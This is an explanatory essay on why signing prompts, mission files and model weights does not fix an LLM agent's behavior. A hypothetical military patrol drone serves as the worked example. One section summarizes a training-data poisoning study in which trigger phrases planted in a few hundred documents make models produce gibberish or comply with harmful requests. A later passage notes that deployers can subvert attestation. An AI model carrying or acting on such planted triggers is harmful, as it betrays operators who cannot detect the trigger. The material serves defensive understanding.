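# Why a signature on a model prompt or configuration does not fix the behavior it causes

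## What a digital signature on a prompt, mission file or model proves

A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value against the file. *Digital Signatures*, a short overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a signature as assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Software companies have signed programs and updates this way for decades. More recently, AI developers have begun to sign the models they publish, and vendors now sell tools for signing prompts, the written instructions given to a language model.

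A language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue text. When engineers connect one to tools or machines so that its output causes actions, the combination is called an agent. An officer who has to approve an agent for military use can sign its instructions. The mathematics behind the signature is about as dependable as anything in computing, but the signature doesn't show what the machine will do, which is mostly what the officer wants to know.

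Take a hypothetical uncrewed patrol aircraft with a language model as its planner. Its mission file, which sets the aircraft's task, area and limits, contains this:

> Watch the 10 kilometers of river in zone 4. Report vehicles that cross. Stay inside the zone. Return at 20% battery.

Two of the unit's three officers must sign the file before the aircraft will load it.

### Hashing, signing and checking

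The ground station first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is the 116-character mission file or a model of more than a hundred gigabytes. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The signing arithmetic is easiest to follow with one officer. It uses a set of mathematical points that a computer can add together. Multiplying a fixed public point G by a number is quick, while working back from the result to the number is out of reach for existing computers. (Quantum computers may change that, and in 2024 the US government approved new signature standards for the purpose.) The officer's secret key is a number s. The public key is the point PK = s·G. To sign, the officer's device does three things:

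1. It picks a fresh random number r and computes R = r·G.
2. It hashes R, PK and the file's fingerprint together into a number c.
3. It computes z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair (R, z). The aircraft already holds PK and receives the file and the signature. It hashes the file, rebuilds c, and checks whether z·G equals R + c·PK. If the file is unchanged, the two sides are equal because z·G is r·G + c·s·G.

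If somebody changes one character, turning "20%" into "10%", roughly half of the fingerprint's 256 bits flip, so c changes too. That changes the right side of the equation but not the left, and the check fails. To make the check pass, the forger would need a new z for the new c, and computing that takes s, which the forger doesn't have.

The check also fails on changes that don't matter, such as when a text editor converts line endings or adds a space at the end. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a failed check permits no conclusion about whether the data is correct, and each organization decides what to do with an invalid signature. So the unit needs a rule for what to do when the aircraft rejects a file, and someone should write it before a crew needs it under time pressure.

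A passing check proves that the officers signed only if PK is theirs and nobody else has their secret key. NIST notes that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. The aircraft therefore needs a trustworthy link between PK and the officers, usually a certificate or a key that technicians installed under supervision. If a thief had the officers' secret key, the thief's signatures would pass the same check as theirs.

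### Two officers out of three

A threshold signature needs a set number of key holders to take part in signing. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one that extends the arithmetic above.

The secret key is hidden as the height of a line at zero. Suppose the key is 5 and the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x. Officer 1 receives f(1) = 8, officer 2 receives f(2) = 11 and officer 3 receives f(3) = 14. Two points determine a line, so officers 1 and 3 can recover the key by computing 3/2 × 8 − 1/2 × 14 = 12 − 7 = 5. Officer 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through officer 1's point. The real protocol does the same with very large numbers and remainder arithmetic.

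In FROST, the officers never put the key back together. In the first round, each of the two signing devices publishes commitments to fresh random numbers. In the second, a coordinating program sends the message to sign, and each device multiplies its key share by its weight and by c, adds its own randomness and returns the result. The coordinator sums the two results into one ordinary pair (R, z). The aircraft checks that pair exactly as if one person had signed, and a single officer's contribution doesn't pass the check.

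The finished signature doesn't reveal which two officers took part, so anyone who judges the approval later also needs the coordinator's log. Alternatively, the unit can collect two separate signatures, which keep the identities. Key distribution is another weak point. Connolly and colleagues leave the method open, and with one method a single trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, so for a while that dealer could sign alone.

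The coordinator supplies the message, and Connolly and colleagues leave it to the surrounding application to check whether the officers ought to sign it. If the ground station shows one file and sends the fingerprint of another, two honest officers will produce a valid signature on a file neither has read. As an easy precaution, each officer's own device should compute the fingerprint from the text that officer is reading.

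### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose everything above went well. The unit then knows that two key holders signed these exact bytes and that the bytes haven't changed since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the file is correct. If a clerk typed zone 4 instead of zone 7 before the file was signed, the signature is still valid. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper by staff of NIST and the National Security Agency, lists the signing of malicious or unauthorized code among the threats to a signing system. It names honest mistakes, poor governance, insiders and intruders as causes, and recommends reviewing code before signing it, since "signed code reflects an organization's acceptance". So a signature is about as good evidence of correctness as the review behind it, which a verifier can't see.

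The unit also cannot tell from the signatures whether the file is safe or whether the officers understood it. A 20% reserve may be too little to fly home from the far end of the zone against a headwind, and a hash check would not detect that. A signature is equally valid whether the officer studied the file for an hour or clicked through it in a queue of forty.

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats a signature as a claim that somebody makes, in the form "as attested by identity A". The claim might be that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it, or that it has some property, such as a score on a test. A recipient who trusts A checks the signature and then believes the claim. If the claim is later found to be false, the recipient trusts A less in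 future.

A bare signature on the patrol aircraft's file doesn't show what the officers claimed about it. They could have meant that the text is authentic, that they read it, or that they watched the planner fly it in simulation. Writing the claim into the signed bytes easily fixes this, but the claim is still only as reliable as the person making it. The coalition notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that a signed test score reflects an evaluation from the time of signing. The coalition's remedy for false claims is to stop trusting whoever made them, which works better for a company choosing model suppliers than for an aircraft already in the air.

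The coalition goes too far when it writes that signing makes model producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". That seems backwards, because NIST describes a signature as evidence the signatory can't easily disown, so a producer who signs a faulty model has helped to document who released it. The same goes for the officers.

### An old file with a good signature

The equation z·G = R + c·PK has no date in it. If it holds on Monday it holds in ten years.

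Suppose the officers sign the zone 4 file on Monday, and on Thursday the command moves the patrol south because friendly engineers have started work on the bank. If an attacker with a copy or a technician who opened the wrong folder then loads Monday's file, its signature will still verify. Presenting an old but valid message as new is called a replay. Software updates have the same problem. The Update Framework, a design for secure update systems, describes attackers who offer an obsolete version to an updater that can't tell it is obsolete, and others who keep an updater from learning about new versions by showing it the same old files indefinitely.

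Barker (2009) pointed out in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signing time inside a message gives no assurance unless the reader can trust the time. She proposed including signed timestamps from a trusted authority, data that the verifier gives the signer, or both. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn that guidance because newer time-stamping standards cover the subject better.

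For the patrol aircraft there are a few workable forms:

- An expiry time inside the signed bytes, for example 18:00 on Monday. The aircraft needs a clock that an enemy can't set back.
- A one-time number. The aircraft generates a random number before the mission, the officers include it in the file they sign, and the aircraft accepts that number once.
- A rising mission number, with the aircraft refusing anything that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. Cooper and colleagues recommend this for software versions. It needs memory that survives a power cut.

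None of these stops an enemy from jamming the link so that Thursday's file never arrives, but an expiry time limits how long Monday's file stays valid.

Ordinary software has to enforce whichever field the unit chooses before the file reaches the planner. If only the language model reads "valid until 18:00", the expiry is just text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it.

An approval does not expire when its signing certificate does. Software publishers usually want signatures to last, and Cooper and colleagues explain that an independent timestamp lets a verifier accept signed code after the signing key has expired. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, describes certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, with a public log so that anyone can verify the result later. That suits a model archive, but an officer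 who sees a certificate with a ten-minute life might wrongly conclude that the approval lapses with it.

### Signing a model

A model is usually a set of files that includes the weights (the numbers learned in training), configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Changing the tokenizer can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same, so checking a signature on the weights alone would not reveal the change.

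The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing format uses one signature to cover all the files in a model bundle. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes signing a list of every file and its hash. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't require repackaging the model. To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the list, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the listed one. Verification fails if any hash doesn't match. For very large files, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing portions separately so that a computer can process them in parallel.

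Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One model marked "Signed" in the catalog, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, takes up 131 gigabytes.

A signature that the publisher adds at release can't reveal tampering by an insider between training and release, so the coalition wants models signed as early as possible and checked as late as possible, ideally just before they load into memory. OpenSSF likewise recommends a check every time somebody uses the model. For the aircraft, that means a check on board, because a check at the depot last month would miss any later changes to the files.

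### Signing a prompt

Prompt signing works like software signing. Someone writes the prompt, an authorized key holder signs it, and a checkpoint verifies the signature before the text reaches the model. *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) describes a design that packages the text, metadata and signature together and checks them against a store of trusted public keys. If an intruder puts an unsigned mission file in the aircraft's storage, the checkpoint rejects it.

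Keyfactor, which sells signing systems, acknowledges in *What is Prompt Signing?* that a prompt, unlike compiled code, has no fixed execution path. It also says that signing doesn't prove an instruction is safe and doesn't cover what the agent reads after launch.

Unlike the patrol aircraft, an older aircraft might have an ordinary signed program as its autopilot. One line of the program compares the battery reading with 20 and, if the reading is 20 or lower, calls the routine that flies home. The processor carries out that comparison as written. The program can still go wrong, because the gauge can fail or the routine can contain a bug. But a reviewer can work out what the line does from the signed bytes, and that conclusion holds on every aircraft that runs them properly.

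On the newer aircraft, the signed bytes are the words "Return at 20% battery". A language model generates a plan from these words and its other inputs. The aircraft might turn back when the gauge reads 20%, or turn back earlier to land with 20% left. Both are reasonable interpretations of the sentence, and the signature is equally valid in either case.

Signing a script is useful even though a script, like a prompt, needs another program to interpret it. This is because a scripting language comes with documentation of what each statement does, and an interpreter that departs from it has a bug somebody can report and fix. No such document settles whether "report vehicles that cross" includes a ferry with two trucks on it. The answer depends on the model version, the software around it and what the model has read so far, and the officers' signature on the mission file covers none of them.

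## Listing everything the behavior depends on, and fixing the model version

Whether the patrol aircraft reports the ferry with two trucks on it is a matter of probability, and four things set the probability. Written in one line:

> a ~ P(action | w, s, p, x)

The sign ~ means that the action a is a draw from the distribution on its right. The letter w stands for the weights, s for the serving software and its settings, and p for the signed prompt, here the mission file. The letter x stands for the context, which is everything else the model receives while it runs, such as camera reports, radio messages and its notes from earlier flights. The action is a draw because a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one. Two runs can therefore differ even if w, s, p and x are all the same, and changing any of them can change the distribution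 itself.

The officers' signature covers only p, so the aircraft's check passes even if the model is last year's, another company's, or missing.

An approver can use the formula to work out how far a test result still applies on the day. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the officers ran the file in simulation and the planner reported the ferry in 95 of 100 runs, which estimates the probability of a report for one particular w, s and x. Since then a crew may have installed a newer model, which would report the ferry in only 60 of 100 runs. If an officer thinks it 90% likely that the old model is still on board, the chance of a report is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%. The signature on the mission file does not raise the 0.9, but a match between the hashes of the installed and tested weights raises it to practically 1.

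### What can change after the officers sign

A checklist needs more than four entries, because each letter covers parts that different people control. The table lists those parts separately for the patrol aircraft, assuming the planner runs on an onboard computer. The integrator is the company that assembles the aircraft's software from components. The last column applies if the model bundle is signed in the OpenSSF format.

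| What the behavior depends on | Who can change it after signing | Does the signed prompt cover it? | Does a signed model bundle cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (w) | The vendor with an update, a maintenance crew, an intruder with access to storage | No | Yes, if the aircraft checks the bundle as it loads |
| Reduced-precision copies of the weights (w) | Whoever compresses the model to fit the aircraft's computer | No | Only if someone signs the copy itself |
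| Tokenizer and chat template (s) | The vendor or the integrator | No | Yes, if both are in the bundle and the serving software uses them |
| Vendor's own instructions (x) | The vendor | No | Rarely, since they usually sit in the application |
| Tool descriptions (x) | The integrator and the suppliers of the tools | No | No |
| Stored memory (x) | The planner on every flight, and anyone with access to the store | No | No |
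| Filters (s) | The vendor or the integrator | No | Only a filter that ships as files in the same bundle |
| Sampling settings (s) | The integrator, or a technician who can edit the configuration | No | Sometimes the defaults, which the serving software can override |
| Serving software (s) | The integrator, and suppliers of drivers and operating systems | No | No, it needs its own code signature |
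| Incoming data (x) | The weather, passers-by, the enemy | No | No |

A signed bundle covers the weights well and several other rows in part. An approver can most easily go wrong on the partial ones.

A small aircraft may not have enough memory for the full model, for example. Thirteen billion weights take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 6.5 at 4 bits. To shrink the model, an engineer rounds every weight to one of the few values that 4 bits can express, which is called quantization. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, which can reverse the order of two possible next words that were almost tied. The rounded file also has a different hash, so the developer's signature on the original doesn't verify on it. Somebody, often the integrator, has to sign the copy, and the officers should find out who.

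*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal from a security company, would link a model to its rounded copy with a signed record. The record lists both hashes, the rounding tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. A limit on the errors would catch a crude swap. But the threats listed in the proposal include models that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding, and small errors don't obviously rule that out.

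The chat template is a short piece of code that joins the mission file, the vendor's instructions and the incoming messages into one text, with markers that identify the source of each part. A template that marks the mission as a user message instead of an operator instruction could change how much weight the model gives it, even though the mission file is identical.

The planner learns what it can do from its tool descriptions. The supplier of the autopilot might rewrite "descend: lower the aircraft to a given height" as "descend: lower the aircraft for a closer look at unidentified vehicles", and would probably consider this a documentation fix. The planner's context would then include a recommendation to fly low over trucks, and the officers would never have seen it.

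Stored memory can also change the behavior. After Monday's flight, the planner might save a note that ferry traffic in zone 4 is routine. On Thursday it reads the note together with "Report vehicles that cross" and may leave the ferry out of the report.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much these outer layers matter together. It compares ChatGPT on its website with what was supposed to be the same model accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, which other software uses. A second model played a user with conspiracy beliefs or signs of mania in 14 conversations of 20 turns for each setup, and research assistants graded the replies for behaviors such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behavior through the programming interface and 7.4 on the website. For GPT-5 the gap was much smaller,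 and the website scored higher.

OpenAI's documentation describes the two routes as serving the same model, and the study assumed this was true. The study notes that the routes could still differ in further training, the vendor's instructions, the tools, the precision of the weights and the filters. Nobody outside the vendor could tell which of these caused the gap. A test of the planner on a vendor's website is therefore poor evidence about the planner on board the aircraft, even if both have the same name.

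### Settings and serving software with the same weights

A setting can change the behavior even when the model files stay the same. Suppose the model gives "report" a score of 2 and "ignore" a score of 1. The serving software divides each score by a number called the temperature, raises e to the result, and scales the two values so that they add up to 1. Editing one line of a configuration file to lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "report" from 73% to 88%.

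Many newer models also have a setting for whether, and for how long, they reason in writing before they answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. Kaplan then asked the copies about other matters, such as whether they would accept being stopped by their operator.

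With reasoning switched on, copies trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice answered no differently from a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same copies gave worse answers the more harmful advice they had seen. So one set of weights could pass a safety test in one setting and do noticeably worse in the other. Operators shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and they have another reason to do so on an aircraft with a small battery. The study tested two small models, which Kaplan had deliberately altered, on chat questions instead of flight plans, so the size of the effect on a planner is unknown. The finding is still a good reason to record the reasoning setting with the test result.

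The serving software can also fail by itself. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's published post-mortem on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while the customer interface stayed the same. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another put stray characters into the output. Customers could not have detected the bugs by checking the model's name on each request.

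### Signed weights with a planted behavior

Even in the best-covered row of the table, the signature shows only that the aircraft carries the weights the publisher signed, and the publisher may not know everything those weights will do.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many malicious documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a few hundred random word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger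 phrase and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. It was almost equally effective on the largest models, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

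The aircraft's hash check can't detect this because the weights were already poisoned when the publisher signed them. Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect it either, since the model behaves normally without the phrase. If the phrase later appears in a radio message or on a sign the camera reads, the planner starts producing nonsense mid-patrol.

Gibberish is a crude attack, and a decent autopilot would reject it and fly home. Planted data that makes the planner do something specific and wrong would be worse, but there is less evidence for it. In smaller experiments, the team made an existing model switch from English to German at a trigger, and used a later stage of training to make another model, Llama 3.1 8B, comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. The claim in Sharif that about 250 documents can compromise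 "models of any size" goes further than the data, because the largest commercial models have well over 13 billion weights and nobody has published the same experiment at that scale.

The same proposal suggests a signed list of training documents, which would help an investigator afterwards. The developer combines the hashes of all the documents into a single signed hash, and can later use it to prove that a given document was in the set, but not that the document was harmless. The signature on the weights also helps after the fact, because once somebody discovers a plant in one model, a unit can compare hashes to find every aircraft that carries the same model.

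### Product names, dated versions and hashes

Everything so far assumes that the unit knows which model it has. When the model runs on the vendor's computers, the unit usually knows only the model's name, and there are different kinds of name.

A product name refers to whatever the vendor currently sells under it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and people who opened ChatGPT found a different model answering. According to Kirgis and colleagues, many complained that it had lost the rapport they had built up with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. A unit planning a patrol can't rely on complaints to get the earlier model back.

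One product name can also cover several models. OpenAI has announced that it may send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. An approver who tested the product only with harmless examples might never have tested the model that handles sensitive conversations.

With a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the vendor promises to keep serving one snapshot under that label. This is much better than an undated name, but the customer still can't check which weights are being served. The customer can verify the weights for itself only by hashing the files, so it needs access to them.

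### What happened when versions changed

The models in the best-known measurement are long out of date, but its design is clear and its result bears directly on signed prompts. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. One set asked the models to think step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

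Accuracy dropped because the prompt's instruction to think step by step stopped working, though the prompt had not changed. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its steps, in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June, its answers averaged 3.9 characters, about enough for "No". It called almost every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy when half the numbers are prime. The instruction had raised accuracy by 24 points in March, from 59.6% without it, but raised it by only 0.1 points in June.

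This is roughly what an officer should worry about with "Return at 20% battery". When somebody has tuned and tested a file on one model version, the whole result can depend on one sentence, and nothing in the file shows which one.

The new versions also made more formatting mistakes in code. Chishti and colleagues cite the published version of the study, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The aircraft's autopilot presumably takes the plan in a fixed format, and a new planner that adds a friendly sentence in front could produce plans the autopilot can't read.

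However, they mistakenly describe this as a change "without any version change". Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different dates. A customer who had requested the March snapshot by its date would have kept the March behavior, at least for as long as OpenAI served it.

Model names without a date offer no such protection. OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as a pointer to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using. Kirgis and colleagues ran their 14 conversations under that name in early October 2025 and compared them with results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, collected in mid-August with the same 14 opening prompts. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in August, and about the reverse in October. The equivalent name for GPT-4o showed no such shift, which makes it less likely that the difference came from how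 the two groups ran the test. The sample is small, another AI model did the grading for this comparison, and talking to a delusional user has little to do with flying. Most people would consider the change an improvement, but it would still have invalidated any approval based on the August tests.

It is less certain whether a model can change while its dated name stays the same. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims to have found one case. In the experiment, a model answered tasks in one of eleven prompting styles, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 compared each answer with a baseline, and a program used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how far the preferences from one kind of task carried over to another, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 0.5 is substantial. In May 2026 the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June,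 with the same procedure and dated name, all eight runs gave exactly 0.

A fault at the intermediary that resold access to the model would explain Liu's results at least as well as a silent update by OpenAI, which Liu concluded was the only plausible explanation. Both batches went through that intermediary. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June through a different one, under the same dated name, the effect was back at 0.99, which Liu treats as support for the update theory. A loop might also produce eight exact zeros if no usable verdicts reached it. Liu presents the finding as one documented case, not a general law. The useful part for the officers is that the label went through an intermediary, and nobody on the receiving end could tell what was behind it.

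Chishti and colleagues report something similar on an even smaller scale. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models through the website, with three to five runs each. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests, and the next day the same prompt produced one that failed a test for safe encoding. They take this as a hint of silent changes to the infrastructure, but ordinary variation would also explain it, since they found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. Their comparisons between named versions are more convincing. Some models returned the requested data format, some wrapped it in extra material, and one wrote JavaScript where the others wrote Python.

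There is good documentation that behavior can change when the model version changes or when the vendor points an existing model name to a different version. Silent changes to the model behind a dated name are plausible but so far poorly documented.

### Writing the version into the mission file

The officers can close part of this gap with the tool they already have. Since they sign the mission file, they can put the identity of the model in it:

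> Planner bundle: SHA-256 4be1…a07c
> Serving software: SHA-256 d93f…52e8
> Temperature 0.2, reasoning on

A small loading program on the aircraft checks the officers' signature, hashes the installed files, compares the hashes with these lines, applies the settings and only then starts the planner. If somebody has replaced the model, the hashes differ and the mission doesn't load. The signature now covers p, w and much of s. It still doesn't cover x, and the vendor's instructions, the tool descriptions and the stored memory need their own lines.

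Ordinary software has to enforce these lines, as it does the expiry time, because the planner can't inspect its own weights. Kaplan similarly points out that if you ask a model whether it has changed, the answer comes from the same parameters that may have changed.

This only works if the unit has the files. With a hosted planner, the officers can only record a dated version and trust the vendor and any intermediary. That is a fairly strong argument for running the model on board when the exact version matters to the mission.

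Under this approach, every model update voids every mission file that names the old model, so a unit with forty approved files must test and sign all forty again. Letting files name "planner X, any version" would save this work, but it would again allow the behavior to change under an existing signature. A reasonable compromise is to delay the update until the unit has rerun its tests on the new version. That is slow, and at least one government is trying to eliminate such delays.

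### How quickly armed forces want to replace models

In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since late 2025, issued an AI strategy as a signated memorandum. The memorandum states that "the Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old." It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI programs, to set up a schedule with vendors that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. Microsoft once needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

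The memorandum also tells program managers who buy AI to enforce modular open system architectures. These have documented interfaces, so another company can fit its own component without help from the main contractor. The stated purpose is to replace components at "commercial velocity". If an aircraft followed this rule, a new w could come from a different company, with a different tokenizer, formatting habits and training.

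These orders require the capacity to replace models quickly, but they aren't evidence of how often units actually replace a fielded model. They apply to the whole department, from office chatbots to battle management, and not specifically to autonomous aircraft. The memorandum's unclassified text has no rule for what happens to prompts approved under the previous model.

The policy has serious arguments in its favor. Newer models are usually more capable, an adversary may field them first, and an old model can have known weaknesses. The memorandum openly accepts the tradeoff, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That might be right for a tool that drafts memos. For the patrol aircraft, the 2023 results are a warning that the latest model may not be the best one for a given prompt, since GPT-3.5 improved on the prime numbers over the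 same months in which GPT-4 got much worse.

A unit under such a policy could get a new model about every month if its vendors release that often. If retesting and signing take three weeks, each approval lasts about one week before the next model arrives. The unit then has to skip either versions or tests, and its officers should decide which before the first update.

### Proving which model ran

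A hash in the mission file fixes which model should run. Someone who judges the flight afterwards, or an ally who was never near the aircraft, may want proof of which model did run. The main technique is hardware attestation. It uses a processor with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and it works roughly like this:

1. As the computer starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and keeps the results where that software can't alter them.
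2. The checker, for example the ground station, sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with its built-in key.
4. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.

The random number prevents the replay of an old answer. The processor normally hashes programs, not model files that a program opens later, so the approved software has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the record. Otherwise, the attestation shows that the right program was running a model, but not which one.

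Attestation at takeoff doesn't connect a particular decision to a particular model, so Sharif proposes signing each output. When the vendor starts a model, it creates a new signing key and issues a record that ties the key to the hash of the weights and to the processor's signed statement. The serving software then signs every output together with the hash of the weights, the hash of the input, the time, a one-time number and a running count. An investigator could trace the sentence "no vehicles crossed" back to the weights that produced it, and from there to the signed list of training documents.

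According to the proposal, dated March 2026, no production system signs each output in a way that binds it to a model version and its training data. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that standardizes internet protocols. It expired on 2 October 2026 and was never a standard. The attestation hardware is further along, since the draft's example uses NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip that already supports it. A small patrol aircraft would need something equivalent on its own, much smaller computer.

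*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates twenty methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. Fifteen of them rely on technology that large commercial providers already run in production. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, though a second person also rated seven of the methods. They describe commercial services, so they don't cover a model on board an aircraft. They also assume that whoever operates the model (the deployer) cooperates. An uncooperative deployer can subvert the attestation or lie about which model is running, and no method was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

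An air force deploying a model has the resources of a state. It owns the aircraft, has unlimited physical access to the processor, writes the list of approved hashes and keeps the logs. This may not matter much inside the unit, where the officers and technicians want the same answer and are mostly guarding against mistakes and intruders. But a foreign inspector or a court would at least want the list fixed before the flight and a copy of the logs held by someone outside the air force.

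Even honest attestation covers only part of the formula. The signed record in the proposal has no field for the temperature, the filters or the reasoning setting, so two runs that differ in important ways could have identical records. The record also doesn't show whether the weights carry a planted behavior. It stores the input only as a hash, so if the inputs are gone, an investigator with a perfect chain of signatures can prove that the approved model received a text with a certain 64-character hash, but has no way to find out that the text included a note about routine ferry traffic.

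## Giving the same model the same prompt twice

Even if the aircraft saved the inputs and the investigator runs the approved model on them, using the same type of computer and the same settings, the planner may still produce a different plan. Some of this variation is deliberate, and engineers can switch it off with a setting. The rest comes from how computers round numbers and is harder to control.

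### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model scores the possible next tokens, and the serving software draws one at random based on those scores and adds it to the text. The model then scores the next position using the longer text. The software divides the scores by the temperature before drawing, so a low temperature favors the highest-scoring tokens. Division by zero is undefined, so at a temperature of zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing.

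Small chances of a different choice add up over a plan. If the planner makes its usual choice 98% of the time at each of 30 points (invented numbers), it produces its usual plan in only 55% of runs.

The draws can be repeated, though, if the program generates its "random" numbers from a starting value, called a seed. The same seed gives the same draws. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling function of this kind in SGLang, a widely used serving program. So a mission file that sets a temperature of 0.2 should also set a seed. But a fixed seed only guarantees the same output if the model's scores are the same each time, and often they aren't.

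### Why answers differ at temperature zero

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, and this makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

- From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again.
- With the small numbers first, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

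Real chips keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a model performs billions of additions to score one token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a program that shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The true sum is zero, but the program got 102 different totals.

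The usual explanation for why the same prompt can get different answers was that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many sums in parallel and adds the parts in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

The lab found that the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because the server is also handling other users' requests. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the software picks the fastest way to divide the arithmetic for a batch of that size. In a small batch, it may split one long sum across several parts of the chip and then combine the partial sums, whereas a large batch may have enough other work to keep the chip busy, so the software leaves each sum whole. The two methods group the additions differently,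 so they round differently. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control.

Rounding rarely changes which token the model chooses, because the best token usually has a clear lead. But suppose "report" scores 2.000 and "ignore" scores 1.999. At temperature zero, the planner always reports. If a different order of addition raises the score of "ignore" by 0.002, the planner always ignores. At a temperature of 0.2, the same shift only lowers the chance of a report from 50.1% to 49.9%. Temperature zero removes the random draw, but it makes the choice in a near-tie depend entirely on rounding.

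In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), Islam, Villarreal and colleagues measured how such tiny differences travel through two open models. Most vanished in the early layers, and a few grew enormously. The team also constructed an input on which the top two tokens almost tied, then changed its numerical form in steps of one ten-billionth. The top token changed between neighboring steps about 16% of the time, with no visible pattern. Because the team chose the near-tie on purpose, the 16% does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

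### Eighty answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab then measured the effect on whole answers. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

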